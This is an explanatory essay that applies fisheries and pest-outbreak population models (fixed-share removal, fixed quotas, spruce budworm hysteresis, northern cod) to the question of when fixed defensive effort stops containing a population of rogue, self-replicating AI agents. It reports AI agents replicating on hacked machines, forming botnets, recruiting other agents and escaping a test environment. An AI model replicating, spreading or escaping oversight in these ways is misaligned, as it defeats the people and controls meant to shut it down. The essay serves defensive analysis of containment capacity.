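# When Fixed Removal Effort Stops Holding Down a Population That Grows Faster and Faster

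## Growth, removal and what it means to hold a population down

Many public programmes remove members of a population that would otherwise grow. Trappers kill rats on islands, health services find and isolate people with an infection, and internet providers cut off hijacked devices. A fishing fleet does the same to a stock of cod, whether or not anyone intends to reduce it. Ecologists and epidemiologists worked out long ago that removal holds a population down as long as it takes members out faster than a small population can add them.

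In a less familiar case, a removal programme that works today keeps the same budget, staff and tools while the population it targets gets steadily better at multiplying. The question is when the programme will fail. Biologists face this question when a pest or pathogen evolves. Since 2026 it has also applied to a still hypothetical case, in which AI systems run without anyone's permission, start more systems like themselves, and improve whenever better AI models become available.

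### Exponential and logistic growth

Let N be the number of members at a given time. If each member adds new ones at a constant average rate, after subtracting those that die or drop out on their own, the population grows exponentially:

dN/dt = rN

The left side is the speed at which N changes. The growth rate r is how much each member adds to that speed before any deliberate removal. A population that follows this equation doubles in a time of ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, so at r = 0.5 per year it doubles about every 1.4 years.

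No population can keep this up. Food, nest sites or uninfected hosts run short, and the usual way to account for the shortage is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which growth stops because room or resources have run out. When N is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket falls towards zero.

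For a population that starts with 100 members, with r = 0.5 per year and K = 10,000, the exponential equation gives about 1,220 members after five years and the logistic equation about 1,100, a difference that few field surveys would detect. After ten years the figures are 14,800 and 6,000, and after twenty they are 2.2 million and just under 10,000.

Doubling the carrying capacity, K, to 20,000 in this example raises the five-year figure only from about 1,100 to 1,150. Carrying capacity hardly affects whether a small population grows, or how fast, but it strongly affects how large the population becomes once nobody is holding it down.

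### Removal, suppression and eradication

The removal rate h is the share of the population that deliberate removal takes out per unit of time. Fisheries scientists split it into two factors, h = qE. Effort E measures how much work goes in, for instance in days at sea, and catchability q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If one boat-day catches 0.03% of the stock, 2,000 boat-days a year give h = 0.6 per year. *Constant effort harvesting model*, a university teaching note, subtracts this removal from logistic growth:

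dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

Removal at a rate of h = 0.6 per year acts continuously on whatever is left, so a population of 100 that never reproduced would lose 45 members in the first year, not 60. The average member would last 1/h, or about 20 months. The rate can exceed 1. At h = 12 per year, the average member lasts a month.

Fixed effort means that E and the tools stay the same. This keeps h constant only if q is also constant. When the surviving rats are the ones that avoid traps, q falls and so does h, even though E has not changed.

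For a small population the bracket is close to 1 again, and the equation shrinks to

dN/dt ≈ (r − h)N

A small population therefore shrinks when the removal rate h exceeds the growth rate r, and grows when r exceeds h. With r = 0.5 and h = 0.6 per year, the population halves about every seven years. If r rises to 0.7 while h stays the same, the population doubles about every seven years. Epidemiologists make much the same comparison using a ratio called the control reproduction number, with 1 as the threshold between growth and decline.

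So the programme in the opening question fails when r rises above h. What counts as failure depends on whether the goal was suppression, which means keeping the population low indefinitely, or eradication, which means removing every member. The two differ most in cost, because spending on suppression never ends.

Eradication can also be slow even when h exceeds r. At r = 0.5 and h = 0.6, a population of 100 takes 46 years to fall to one member. Raising h to 1.0 shortens that to nine years. The smooth equation never reaches zero, and in a real population chance determines what happens to the last few members.

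All of this assumes a closed population. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, considers an open one, using the example of a coding agent that may copy itself to split up large tasks. A small fraction of the copies start spawning outside the authorised environment, and monitoring removes those fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Every unauthorised lineage then dies out, but the expected number of unauthorised copies can still grow without bound because the authorised population keeps expanding and producing new ones.

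If five members a year arrive from outside in the earlier example, with r = 0.5 and h = 0.6, the population settles at 50, where the net loss of 0.1 per member per year balances the arrivals. If the arrivals double, it settles at 100. With steady arrivals, an h above r suppresses the population to a level that depends on the inflow, but no longer eradicates it.

The following symbols keep their meaning from here on.

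| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N | Population size | Number of members at a given time |
| r | Growth rate | How fast a small population grows per member and per unit of time, before deliberate removal |
| K | Carrying capacity | Size at which growth stops for want of room or resources |
| h = qE | Removal rate | Share that deliberate removal takes out per unit of time: catchability q times effort E |
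| H | Fixed quota | Removal of the same number of members per unit of time, whatever the population's size |
| R_c | Control reproduction number | Average number of new cases that one case causes while control measures are in force |
| D | Doubling time of the growth rate | Time in which r itself doubles, as distinct from the population |

### What counts as a rogue AI population

A rogue AI population is a set of AI systems that run without authorisation and can add further running systems. This definition follows the mathematical model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), in which the members are active AI systems, not machines, processes or single requests to a model on someone else's servers. Copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, does not by itself increase the population size, N. N grows only when another system is running and can help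 to add more. A controller and its subagents count as one member if they act as one system.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision, so copying files alone doesn't count. Crawley and Tanaka's definition also requires the new agent to function, but it doesn't have to resemble the original as closely. An agent could therefore increase the population without copying itself by using stolen credentials to run more agents on a commercial service, installing a model that anyone can download, or recruiting an AI system that is already running.

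Reproduction is harder to define for machines. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published experiments in which an agent pooled the computing power of cheap internet-connected devices to run a model. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, objected in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that this was "not full propagation", because the model was split across several devices. He expects a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices) to put only a small coordination tool on most machines and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

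Counting running systems answers the objection. Forty hijacked television boxes that jointly run one model count as one member, and a device that only relays instructions does not count. The number of infected devices, which network operators usually see, may therefore be a poor guide to N.

The best-known incident so far is a borderline case under the definition. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that they did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power. They ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so OpenAI could have shut them down. Crawley and Tanaka nevertheless treat the recruiting of running agents in that incident as a way a population adds members. A stricter reading seems better for comparing r with h, since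 a population whose owner can switch it off in one step does not need a removal programme.

AI models have replicated themselves in controlled tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Reworr, Kotov and colleagues, 2026) reports replication on computers that the agents hacked, and Anthropic saw it on a simplified network, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). As of November 2026, nobody appears to have documented a self-sustaining population in the wild. Anthropic's view in October, as paraphrased by Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, was that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US aviation in November, investigators found technical faults behind them, according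 to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

### Why better models could raise r

Crawley and Tanaka also give an expression for the growth rate, which shows where better models would enter. Suppose that members act independently, each making one attempt after another to add systems. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds (the paper has q, which fisheries scientists already use for catchability), κ the average number of systems that a success adds, and τ the average time that an attempt takes. The population loses a fraction μ of its members during that time. Then it grows at the rate

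(κp − μ) / τ

The term μ combines ordinary losses, such as an exhausted computing budget or an expired password, with losses that defenders cause. In the equations above, ordinary losses belong in r and deliberate removal in h, so r equals κp/τ minus the ordinary losses per unit of time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt takes ten days, one attempt in five succeeds, and each success adds one system. Each member then adds 0.02 systems per day. With ordinary losses of 0.005 per day, r is 0.015 per day, and the population doubles in about 46 days. A better model that succeeds twice as often raises r to 0.035. If it also needs only five days per attempt, r reaches 0.075 and the doubling time drops to nine days. The two improvements together quadruple additions but multiply r by five, because ordinary losses stay the same.

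If defenders find and shut down systems at h = 0.05 per day, a system lasts 20 days on average. At that rate, they remove systems faster than the original population adds them, and this is still true after the success rate doubles. Once the attempts also get faster, the population grows despite the removals.

Some evidence supports each half of this. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that success in replication tests by the security lab Palisade Research rose steeply within a year as models improved, though the target machines had weak defences. Replication could still become much faster on poor hardware, where Anthropic estimates that parts of the process could take days. A population could also benefit without training anything, by installing each better model that developers release for download. On a smaller scale, copies of a model in Anthropic's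 experiments passed notes to their successors and got better at setting up the model on new devices.

The growth rate of a whole population can rise even when each member's rate stays the same, because variants that reproduce faster become more common. Cadotte shows that this selection can push a population's average rate of unauthorised reproduction past a limit. Suppose 99 systems have r = 0.03 per day, one has r = 0.08, and both sorts are removed at h = 0.05. The total falls to 41 after 50 days, so removal appears to be working, but by day 150 it is back at 95, of which 90 are the fast variant.

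But a rising r is not inevitable, because the chance p depends on the target as much as on the attacker. Bailey expects misbehaving agents to "have a hard time if they're up against hardened devices," and better AI may also help to patch those devices. Defenders can therefore both raise h and lower r, and Anthropic has proposed measures that do each. An internet provider that restricts an infected customer to a short list of safe websites raises h. A ban on easily guessed default passwords, which Britain already has for connected devices, lowers p and therefore r.

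## Removing a fixed share or a fixed number

A small population starts to grow once r exceeds h, and crowding eventually stops the growth. The size it reaches depends on how removal changes with population size. Searchers who find half of a population every year remove more members as the population grows. An office that can process 1,000 cases a month removes 1,000, whether the population has 2,000 members or 9,000. As r rises, removing a fixed share becomes gradually less effective at controlling the population, but removing a fixed number can fail suddenly.

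Fisheries scientists have models for removing a fixed share and for removing a fixed number. Schaefer's *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations* (1954) added fishing to a law of population growth and applied the result to Pacific halibut and the California sardine. In the same year, the economist H. Scott Gordon explained that an unregulated fleet tends to overfish because boats keep joining as long as fishing is profitable. Colin Clark's *Mathematical Bioeconomics* became the classic textbook. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online lecture that credits all three, derives both models with little more than school algebra.

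### A fixed share

With a constant removal rate, the population stops changing when logistic growth, rN(1 − N/K), equals removal, hN. Dividing both by N gives r(1 − N/K) = h, and therefore

N = K(1 − h/r)

As the population gets more crowded, each member adds fewer new ones, and the population settles at the size where that rate has fallen to h. This size falls towards zero as h approaches r. When h exceeds r, the formula gives a negative size, and a real population dies out.

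The table shows what happens to a population with K = 10,000 when removal stays at h = 0.5 per year and r takes different values.

| Growth rate r (per year) | Level where the population settles | Share of K | Members removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1,667 | 17% | 833 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 75% | 3,750 |

As r rises past 0.5, the population settles at a gradually higher level, from 2% of K at r = 0.51 to 9% at r = 0.55. If r falls back below 0.5, or defenders raise h above r, the population declines to zero again. Mathematicians call this a transcritical bifurcation. *Constant effort harvesting model* explains that the equilibria at zero and K(1 − h/r) meet when h equals r and swap stability there.

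The same teaching note rewrites the equation as logistic growth with a growth rate of r − h and a carrying capacity of K(1 − h/r), which makes it easy to calculate how much time the defenders have. At r = 0.6, a population of 100 grows at 0.1 per year and takes about 27 years to reach half its final size. At r = 2, it reaches half its final size in just under three years.

"Gradual" here is relative to K. Two per cent of 10,000 is 200 members, which might be tolerable. If K were ten million, the same small excess of r over h would eventually leave 200,000.

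An agency that measures success by the number of members it removes could easily misread the last column of the table. The number removed more than quadruples as r rises from 0.6 to 2, but effort stays the same and the population also more than quadruples.

In a fishery, the last column is the yearly catch, hK(1 − h/r). For a given r, the catch is zero when h is zero or equal to r. It peaks halfway between, at h = r/2, where the stock settles at K/2 and the catch is rK/4. Fisheries scientists call this maximum catch the maximum sustainable yield, the most that a stock can support year after year.

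### A fixed quota

If defenders remove H members per unit of time regardless of how many there are, the equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

On a graph of growth against population size, growth is a hump. It is zero at N = 0 and at N = K, and it peaks at rK/4 when N = K/2. The quota is a horizontal line. If the line lies above the hump, removal beats growth at every size and any population disappears. If it lies lower, it cuts the hump at two sizes, which solve the quadratic equation N² − KN + HK/r = 0:

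N = (K/2) × (1 ± √(1 − 4H/(rK)))

The smaller solution is a critical population size. A population just below it grows by less than the quota, so it shrinks. As it shrinks, its growth weakens further while the quota stays the same, so the decline speeds up until nothing is left. A population just above the critical size grows until it reaches the larger solution, a stable level where crowding has slowed growth to match the quota.

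When H equals rK/4 the two solutions meet at K/2, and with any larger quota they vanish. Mathematicians call this a fold.

Suppose K = 10,000 again, the quota is 1,000 members a month, and r is now a monthly rate. The fold lies at r = 0.4 per month.

| Growth rate r (per month) | Largest population the quota contains | Level a larger population approaches |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | any size | none |
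| 0.5 | about 2,764 | about 7,236 |
| 1 | about 1,127 | about 8,873 |
| 2 | about 528 | about 9,472 |

Once r passes 0.4, a large population that the quota would have removed completely survives with about 5,000 members. The quota can still contain a small population at that point. A population of 1,000 adds 900r members a month, so the quota holds it down until r reaches 1.11. At r = 1.2, the same population passes 5,000 in under five months and ends up near 9,100.

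When r is large, the critical size is close to H/r, so doubling r roughly halves the largest population that a quota can contain. The carrying capacity, K, has little effect. At r = 2, doubling K to 20,000 only lowers the critical size from 528 to 513.

Even below the fold, removing a population "of any size" can take a long time. The quota clears a population of 10,000 in two years at r = 0.3 but takes seven and a half years at r = 0.39, because at around 5,000 members the population grows by up to 975 a month and the quota removes only 1,000.

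At r = 0.5, the quota eliminates a population of 2,700, just below the critical size, in about 15 months, but one of 2,800, just above it, grows to 5,000 in 21 months and continues towards 7,236. Hardly any survey of a hidden population could tell these two starting sizes apart.

*Harvest Models*, a spreadsheet exercise for ecology students, asks which model works better when managers misjudge the growth rate. Suppose defenders underestimate r by about a tenth. If they remove a fixed share of 0.5 per year, expecting r to be 0.49 when it is actually 0.54, they are left with 741 members, or 7% of K. If they remove the quota of 1,000 a month, expecting r to be 0.39 when it is actually 0.43, they are left with about 6,300 of the 10,000 members they set out to clear.

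### The same inequality read in reverse

A fisheries manager wants to keep h below r and H below rK/4, the largest catch that can be sustained, while a defender wants to exceed both limits. A quota above rK/4 will clear a population of any size. A defender using the fisheries literature therefore has to treat collapse as the goal and recovery as the failure in much of it.

QuantEcon simulates fisheries in which growth varies randomly from year to year. The stock has a growth rate r of 0.5 per year and a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes, so its maximum sustainable yield is 125 tonnes. Eight fisheries hold fishing effort constant at the level that would produce this catch on average, and eight others take exactly 125 tonnes every year. With constant effort, the catch falls with the stock in bad years, and every stock recovers. Under the fixed quota, several stocks collapse to zero within the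 century.

For a defender, this self-correction is the drawback of removing a fixed share at a rate below r, since removals fall whenever the population does and let it recover. A quota can also fail by chance, because a few months of unusually strong growth may carry a contained population over the critical size, and the same quota then cannot bring it back down.

A fixed quota also cannot hold a population at a steady low level. The only stable level above zero is more than half of carrying capacity (K/2), so the population moves toward either that level or elimination. An agency that wanted to hold it at 500 members would have to keep adjusting the quota.

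In *Dynamics and bifurcations of a family of piecewise smooth maps*, Liz and Lois-Prados (2020) analyse a rule meant to protect fish stocks from the sudden collapses that fixed quotas can cause. The fleet may catch up to H fish, but it must leave at least T, and it catches nothing when the stock is below T. In their model, the stock can stay at T as long as H is at least one season's growth from T.

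A suppression programme could follow the same rule by removing whatever exceeds a tolerated level, up to its capacity. Suppose the tolerated level is 500 and the capacity is 1,000 a month, as before. At r = 1, the 500 members add 475 a month, which takes up less than half the capacity, and the programme can absorb a surge to just over 1,100. At r = 2, they add 950, and the programme cannot contain a surge past 528. At r = 2.2, they add 1,045, and the programme fails even without a surge. Because the population would have stayed at 500 almost until then, the warning sign would have been the rising share of capacity in use, not the population's size.

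### Northern cod

Managers of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador tried both quotas and target shares before the stock collapsed. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, scientists at Canada's fisheries department, described the fishery's history in their 1991 paper *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, mostly by foreign fleets, and fell to 140,000 tonnes in 1978.

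The international commission in charge introduced quotas during the 1970s. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, it overestimated both the abundance of the cod and their growth rate, and so allowed more fishing than the stock could sustain. From 1973 to 1976 the fleets caught less than their quotas allowed, although they were removing fish at a rate close to 1 per year. The quotas therefore did not limit the catch in those years, which depended instead on how many fish the boats could find.

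Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and aimed to catch a modest fixed share of the stock, at first 0.16 per year and later about 0.20. But managers need to know the size of the stock to turn a share into a quota in tonnes. In the 1987 assessment, scientists estimated it at about 1.5 million tonnes. In later assessments, scientists concluded that the 1986 stock had been only about 60% as large as first estimated.

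Baird and colleagues give several reasons for the error. Catches per unit of commercial fishing effort more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. Research surveys always gave lower estimates, and the assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two without a good reason for weighting them equally. Then a misleadingly high survey result in 1986 seemed to confirm the optimistic view.

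Early in 1989, the revised estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for that year, but the actual quota was 235,000 tonnes. If catching 125,000 tonnes means a removal rate of 0.20 per year, then catching 235,000 tonnes from the same average stock means a rate of nearly 0.38. A fixed quota H takes a larger share, H/N, as the stock N shrinks.

On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, banned commercial fishing for northern cod (Schrank and Roy, 2013, *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*). Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* reports a model estimate that careful management after 1977 could have sustained a catch of around 200,000 tonnes a year. Between 1982 and 1989 the fleets took between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year.

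Researchers still disagree about how much of the final collapse was due to fishing. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* describes wide agreement that overfishing caused the decline of the 1960s and 1970s, but competing explanations for the decline of the early 1990s. Baird and colleagues had attributed the most recent decline to unusually few young fish from 1983 and 1984. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman studied six collapsed Canadian cod populations and found no such shortage in the generations that mattered most. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20% drop.

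Even the role of commercial catch rates in the collapse is open to question. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) tests whether relying on them too heavily brought it about, because researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data. Northern cod is therefore weak evidence that a fold exists in nature, but much better evidence that managers can aim for one removal rate and get almost twice that rate.

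The stock has since come back. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) places it in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the ban and announces a quota increase from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) objects that the government overstates the recovery and plays down the scarcity of older fish and of food.

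On either view, a population that had collapsed grew again after most of the removal stopped. Lingcod on the US Pacific coast recovered much faster. QuantEcon puts their low point, in 1993, at 27% of the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield, or about 13% of K in the Schaefer model. Managers cut catches sharply in 1999, and by 2004 the stock had passed the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, helped by a strong generation born in 1999. A defender who cuts the budget as soon as a population has collapsed should expect that population to grow back too.

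### Technological creep

Boats recorded as the same amount of effort catch more fish over time because they get better engines, sonar and satellite navigation. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep. Effort E stays the same while catchability q rises, so the removal rate h also rises.

In 2019, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated the size of the effect from 51 case studies with data from 1860 to 2011, according to The Ubyssey's *'Technological creep' in fishing technology presents resource management challenge*. On average, fishing power grew by 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. In Palomares's illustration, quoted by the University of British Columbia, a fleet of ten boats would have the power of twenty of today's boats a generation later, and of forty a generation after that.

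Other estimates are mostly higher. The review *Technological development in fisheries management* gives 3.2% a year. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* finds an average of 3.5%, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones.

The rate of creep matters over a few decades. Suppose a fixed number of boats starts with a removal rate of 0.4 per year on a stock with r = 0.6. If creep raises the removal rate by 2% a year, it passes r after about 20 years, and the stock then declines toward zero even though no boats were added. The removal rate passes r after about 29 years at 1.4% creep and about eight years at 5%.

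Creep also distorts estimates of population size. Catch per unit of effort equals qN, so managers who assume that q is constant mistake better gear for more fish. In *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022) fished in Norway with old and new types of trap and caught about 0.22 lobsters per haul in the oldest type and 0.88 in the newest. They then corrected a catch record that begins in 1928. Lobsters appear to have become 8% more abundant since 1980 in the uncorrected record, but the corrected record shows a 57% decline.

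This estimate is probably conservative, because Kleiven and colleagues corrected for the traps but had no data on satellite navigation, echo-sounders or the move into deeper water.

A defender could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a population is shrinking when its members have become better at hiding. Better hiding lowers q, so the same staff find fewer members per hour, just as they would if the population were shrinking. To tell the two apart, defenders need a second measure that does not depend on the same search, such as a planted sample of known size. If searchers used to find 60 of 100 planted targets in a month and now find 30, they have become worse at searching, regardless of the trend in their other finds.

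In *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) state that keeping removal constant requires permitted effort to equal the target removal rate divided by the current q, so regulators must cut effort as gear improves. They compare this to a Red Queen race, where one must keep running to stay in place. In their simulations, better technology under weak regulation keeps profits up and steadies the catch for a while, even as the fish stock continues to decline. Defenders facing better evasion would instead have to increase effort. If q fell by 5% a year, they would need about 5.3% more effort each year to keep h constant.

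A rate of two to five per cent a year may be a poor guide to how fast software changes. *Longline and purse seine CPUE effort creep in tuna stock assessments*, a paper for the tuna commission of the western and central Pacific, cites a study of 1,757 areas of technology in the US patent system, which found that the fastest-improving areas almost always depended on software. The paper still treats a constant yearly percentage as a reasonable assumption where detailed information is missing.

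### Limited by search or by cases handled

The official description of a programme is not enough to determine which model fits it. Northern cod had quotas in the mid-1970s, but the boats never filled them, so the catch depended on how many fish they could find. Conversely, an agency with a fixed staff works as if it had a quota when every removal takes a week of paperwork and cases are piling up, even though it sounds like a case of fixed effort.

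The better model depends on what limits the rate of removal. If staff spend their time searching and remove each member soon after finding it, doubling the population roughly doubles the number of removals, so the fixed share fits better. If staff already have a queue of members they have found but not yet removed, a larger population only lengthens the queue, so the quota fits better. Managers can usually check this in their own records, where a growing backlog and a flat number of removals per month point to a quota.

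Neither description holds at every population size. When the population is nearly gone, staff can meet a quota of 1,000 a month only if they can still find that many members, and even a fixed share may be too optimistic if the last members are the hardest to find. When the population is large, removal by search becomes a quota once searches find more members than staff can handle, just as an epidemic can produce more patients than clinics can treat.

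Suppose searchers find members at a rate of 0.5 per month, staff can remove at most 1,000 a month, and K is again 10,000. Staff reach their limit when the population reaches 2,000. A small population dies out if r is below 0.5 per month. At r = 0.6 it settles at 1,667, as the fixed-share model predicts, but there is now also a critical size, at about 2,113. At r = 0.625 the low level reaches 2,000, where staff work at full capacity. If r rises any further, the low level disappears and the population climbs to about 8,000.

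Control is therefore lost slowly, then suddenly, and regaining it takes more removals than keeping it did. At r = 0.625, removing 1,000 a month is just enough to hold the population at 2,000. If the population reaches 8,000, bringing it back down to 2,000 takes more than 1,560 removals a month.

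## When removal works poorly on a small population

The removal rate falls as the population shrinks if the last members are the hardest to find, or if staff who rarely find anything drift into other work. It also falls in a large population, once staff are removing as many members as they can. Ecologists worked out the consequences of this combination for the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips the needles from fir and spruce in eastern North America.

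### How birds hunt budworm

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, described the birds' catch with an S-shaped curve. Birds have plenty of other food, so when budworm is scarce they come across it only by chance. As it becomes more common, they learn that it is worth looking for, and their catch rises faster than the budworm population. Eventually the birds can eat no more, and because they defend territories, extra birds cannot simply move in. The number of budworm that the birds remove per unit of time is

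B × N² / (A² + N²)

where B is the most that they can remove and A is the population size at which they remove half of B. The full equation is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − BN² / (A² + N²)

Suppose human defenders face the same curve, again with K = 10,000 and a capacity of 1,000 removals a month, so B = 1,000. Let A = 1,000 as well.

| Population N | Members removed per month | Removal rate h (per month) |
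|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 800 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 962 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 990 | 0.10 |

The removal rate in the last column is BN/(A² + N²). It peaks at B/(2A) when N equals A and falls towards zero on either side. So a small enough population always grows, no matter how large the budget is. Defenders can hold it at a low level but cannot eradicate it in this model.

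### Two stable levels

The equation has four parameters, but only two combinations of them determine how many stable levels there are. Ludwig and colleagues measure the population in units of A, so that n = N/A, and define

R = rA/B and Q = K/A

R compares growth with removal and has nothing to do with the control reproduction number R_c. At R = 0.5, the growth rate r equals the peak removal rate. Q is the carrying capacity in units of A. The population stops changing where growth per member equals removal per member:

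R(1 − n/Q) = n / (1 + n²)

The left side is a straight line that falls from R to zero as crowding increases. The right side is a hump that peaks at n = 1. The line meets the hump at one or three population sizes, except in borderline cases where it just touches the hump.

In the example, Q is 10, and R has the same numerical value as r per month because A and B are both 1,000. At R = 0.5, the condition becomes n³ − 10n² + 21n − 10 = 0. Its solutions are about 0.68, 2 and 7.32, which correspond to about 680, 2,000 and 7,320 members.

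A population of 100 grows to 680 and stays there. One of 1,500 shrinks to the same level, because at that size defenders remove members faster than the population adds them. Above 2,000, the defenders are too close to their maximum removal rate to keep up, and the population grows to 7,320. The critical population size is therefore 2,000. Under a fixed quota, a population that starts below the critical size disappears, but here it settles at 680.

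| Growth rate r (per month) | Stable low level | Critical size | Stable high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 320 | none | none |
| 0.40 | 460 | 3,690 | 5,840 |
| 0.50 | 680 | 2,000 | 7,320 |
| 0.55 | 930 | 1,400 | 7,670 |
| 0.57 | none | none | 7,780 |

As r rises, the low level and the critical size get closer, and they meet at 1,140 members when r is about 0.56. If r is any higher, the low level no longer exists, and the population climbs to about 7,700.

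If r then falls back to 0.55, the low level exists again, but the population stays high because it is far above the critical size. It returns to the low level only when r falls below about 0.38. At that point the high level, by then about 4,800 members, disappears, and the population drops to about 440. When r is between 0.38 and 0.56, whether the population is large or small depends on its earlier size, which is called hysteresis.

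Defenders who cannot lower r have to lower R = rA/B by raising B, their removal capacity. They lose control when R rises to 0.56 and regain it when R falls to 0.38, so they need about 46% more capacity than they had when they lost control.

### What it takes to regain control

Ludwig and colleagues find both thresholds by finding where the line just touches the hump. This happens when R = 2n³/(1 + n²)² and Q = 2n³/(n² − 1). For each Q, solving the second equation for n gives the values to put into the first. The gap between the thresholds for losing and regaining control widens quickly as Q increases.

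| Q = K/A | R where control is lost | R where control returns | Capacity needed, as a multiple of the capacity that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 6.4 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 38 |

So 46% is a mild case. If K is less than about 5.2 times A, the population rises smoothly with r instead of jumping.

When Q is large, defenders lose control once r exceeds about B/2A, the peak removal rate. They regain it once B exceeds about rK/4, which is also the quota that clears a population of any size. Better detection, which lowers A, therefore helps much more before the jump than after it, when members are easy to find but there are too few people to deal with them. In the example, halving A to 500 nearly doubles the growth rate the programme can withstand, from 0.56 to 1.05 per month. If the population has already escaped at r =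 0.56, halving A reduces the capacity needed to bring it back only from about 1,460 removals a month to 1,410.

### Why the low level gives little warning

As r rises from 0.40 to 0.55 in the example, the low level doubles from 460 to 930, but the line would look nearly flat on a chart scaled to 10,000 members. Removals rise from about 180 a month to 460, which could also be mistaken for success. Staff would not be overloaded, because they use only 56% of their capacity just before control fails.

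As r rises, the critical size changes much more than the low level does. Pushing the population over the critical size would take a sudden influx of more than 3,200 members at r = 0.40, but about 470 would be enough at r = 0.55. Defenders can't observe the critical size directly, so apart from statistical warning signs in how the population fluctuates, they have to calculate it from estimates of r, A, B and K.

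Even crossing the threshold may go unnoticed for a while. In Ludwig and colleagues' calculations, budworm took several years to increase appreciably after the birds could no longer control it, because the birds still slowed its growth. If r rises from 0.55 to 0.57 in the example and stays there, the population takes a little over three years to grow from 930 to 1,500, but only another year and a half to reach 5,000.

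Defenders can use that delay if they know about it. For almost two years the population stays below 1,200, and a 4% increase in capacity would still return it to the low level. Once the population has settled near 7,800, defenders need 48% more capacity than they started with to bring it back down.

Other formulas with the same general shape produce similar jumps. Rietkerk and van de Koppel (1997) state that grazing land may have two states if animals eat sparse vegetation faster than it grows but can't eat dense vegetation as fast as it grows. They cite a 1977 review of such thresholds and breakpoints by the ecologist Robert May.

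Beisner et al. (2003) describe two ways ecologists use the idea of alternative stable states. Some treat the environment as fixed and ask which states a community can reach. Others, such as May, ask what happens when the environment changes. A removal programme can likewise fail through a sudden influx at constant r or through a slow rise in r, and defenders who watch only for surges will miss the slow rise.

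### The budworm in the model

Ludwig and colleagues first estimated Q from guesses that an experienced forester could make. An average branch feeds 100 to 300 larvae, and the birds reach half their maximum catch at one or two larvae per branch, so Q lies between 50 and 300. Detailed field data then gave a Q of about 302. By the table above, R would have to fall to roughly a fortieth of its value at the start of an outbreak before the birds regained control.

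Budworm can multiply about fivefold in a year, but in this model an outbreak does not require it to breed any faster. The birds search branches, and as a forest grows they have more branches to search. A therefore rises with the forest's total branch area, and so does R. In a young forest R is low and the birds keep budworm rare. From the field parameters, R in a mature forest is 0.994, so it passes the threshold of about 0.5 when the trees have reached half of their mature branch area. (The paper's text gives 1.72 for a mature forest in one place, but this doesn't fit the parameters in its own table.)

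The outbreak ends because the larvae destroy the forest they live on, which brings R down again. Removing too little from a large population can keep an outbreak going by preserving the resource the population would otherwise exhaust. Ludwig and colleagues connect their model to the "perpetual outbreak" in New Brunswick, where insecticide killed enough larvae to keep the trees alive but not enough to end the outbreak, and the surviving trees kept feeding budworm.

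### Does budworm really have two levels?

Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) warn that field observations provide only suggestive evidence of alternative stable states, and that a good diagnosis also needs experiments and models. Diagnosis is difficult even for budworm, which foresters have studied intensively since 1945.

*Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm* (Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence on budworm outbreaks, which peak every 25 to 40 years in eastern Canada. A branch holds hundreds of larvae during an outbreak, but budworm is almost undetectable between outbreaks. The outbreak that began in the mid-1970s severely defoliated nearly 52 million hectares. Another began in 2006 on about 6,000 hectares in Quebec and covered 6.3 million hectares by 2015.

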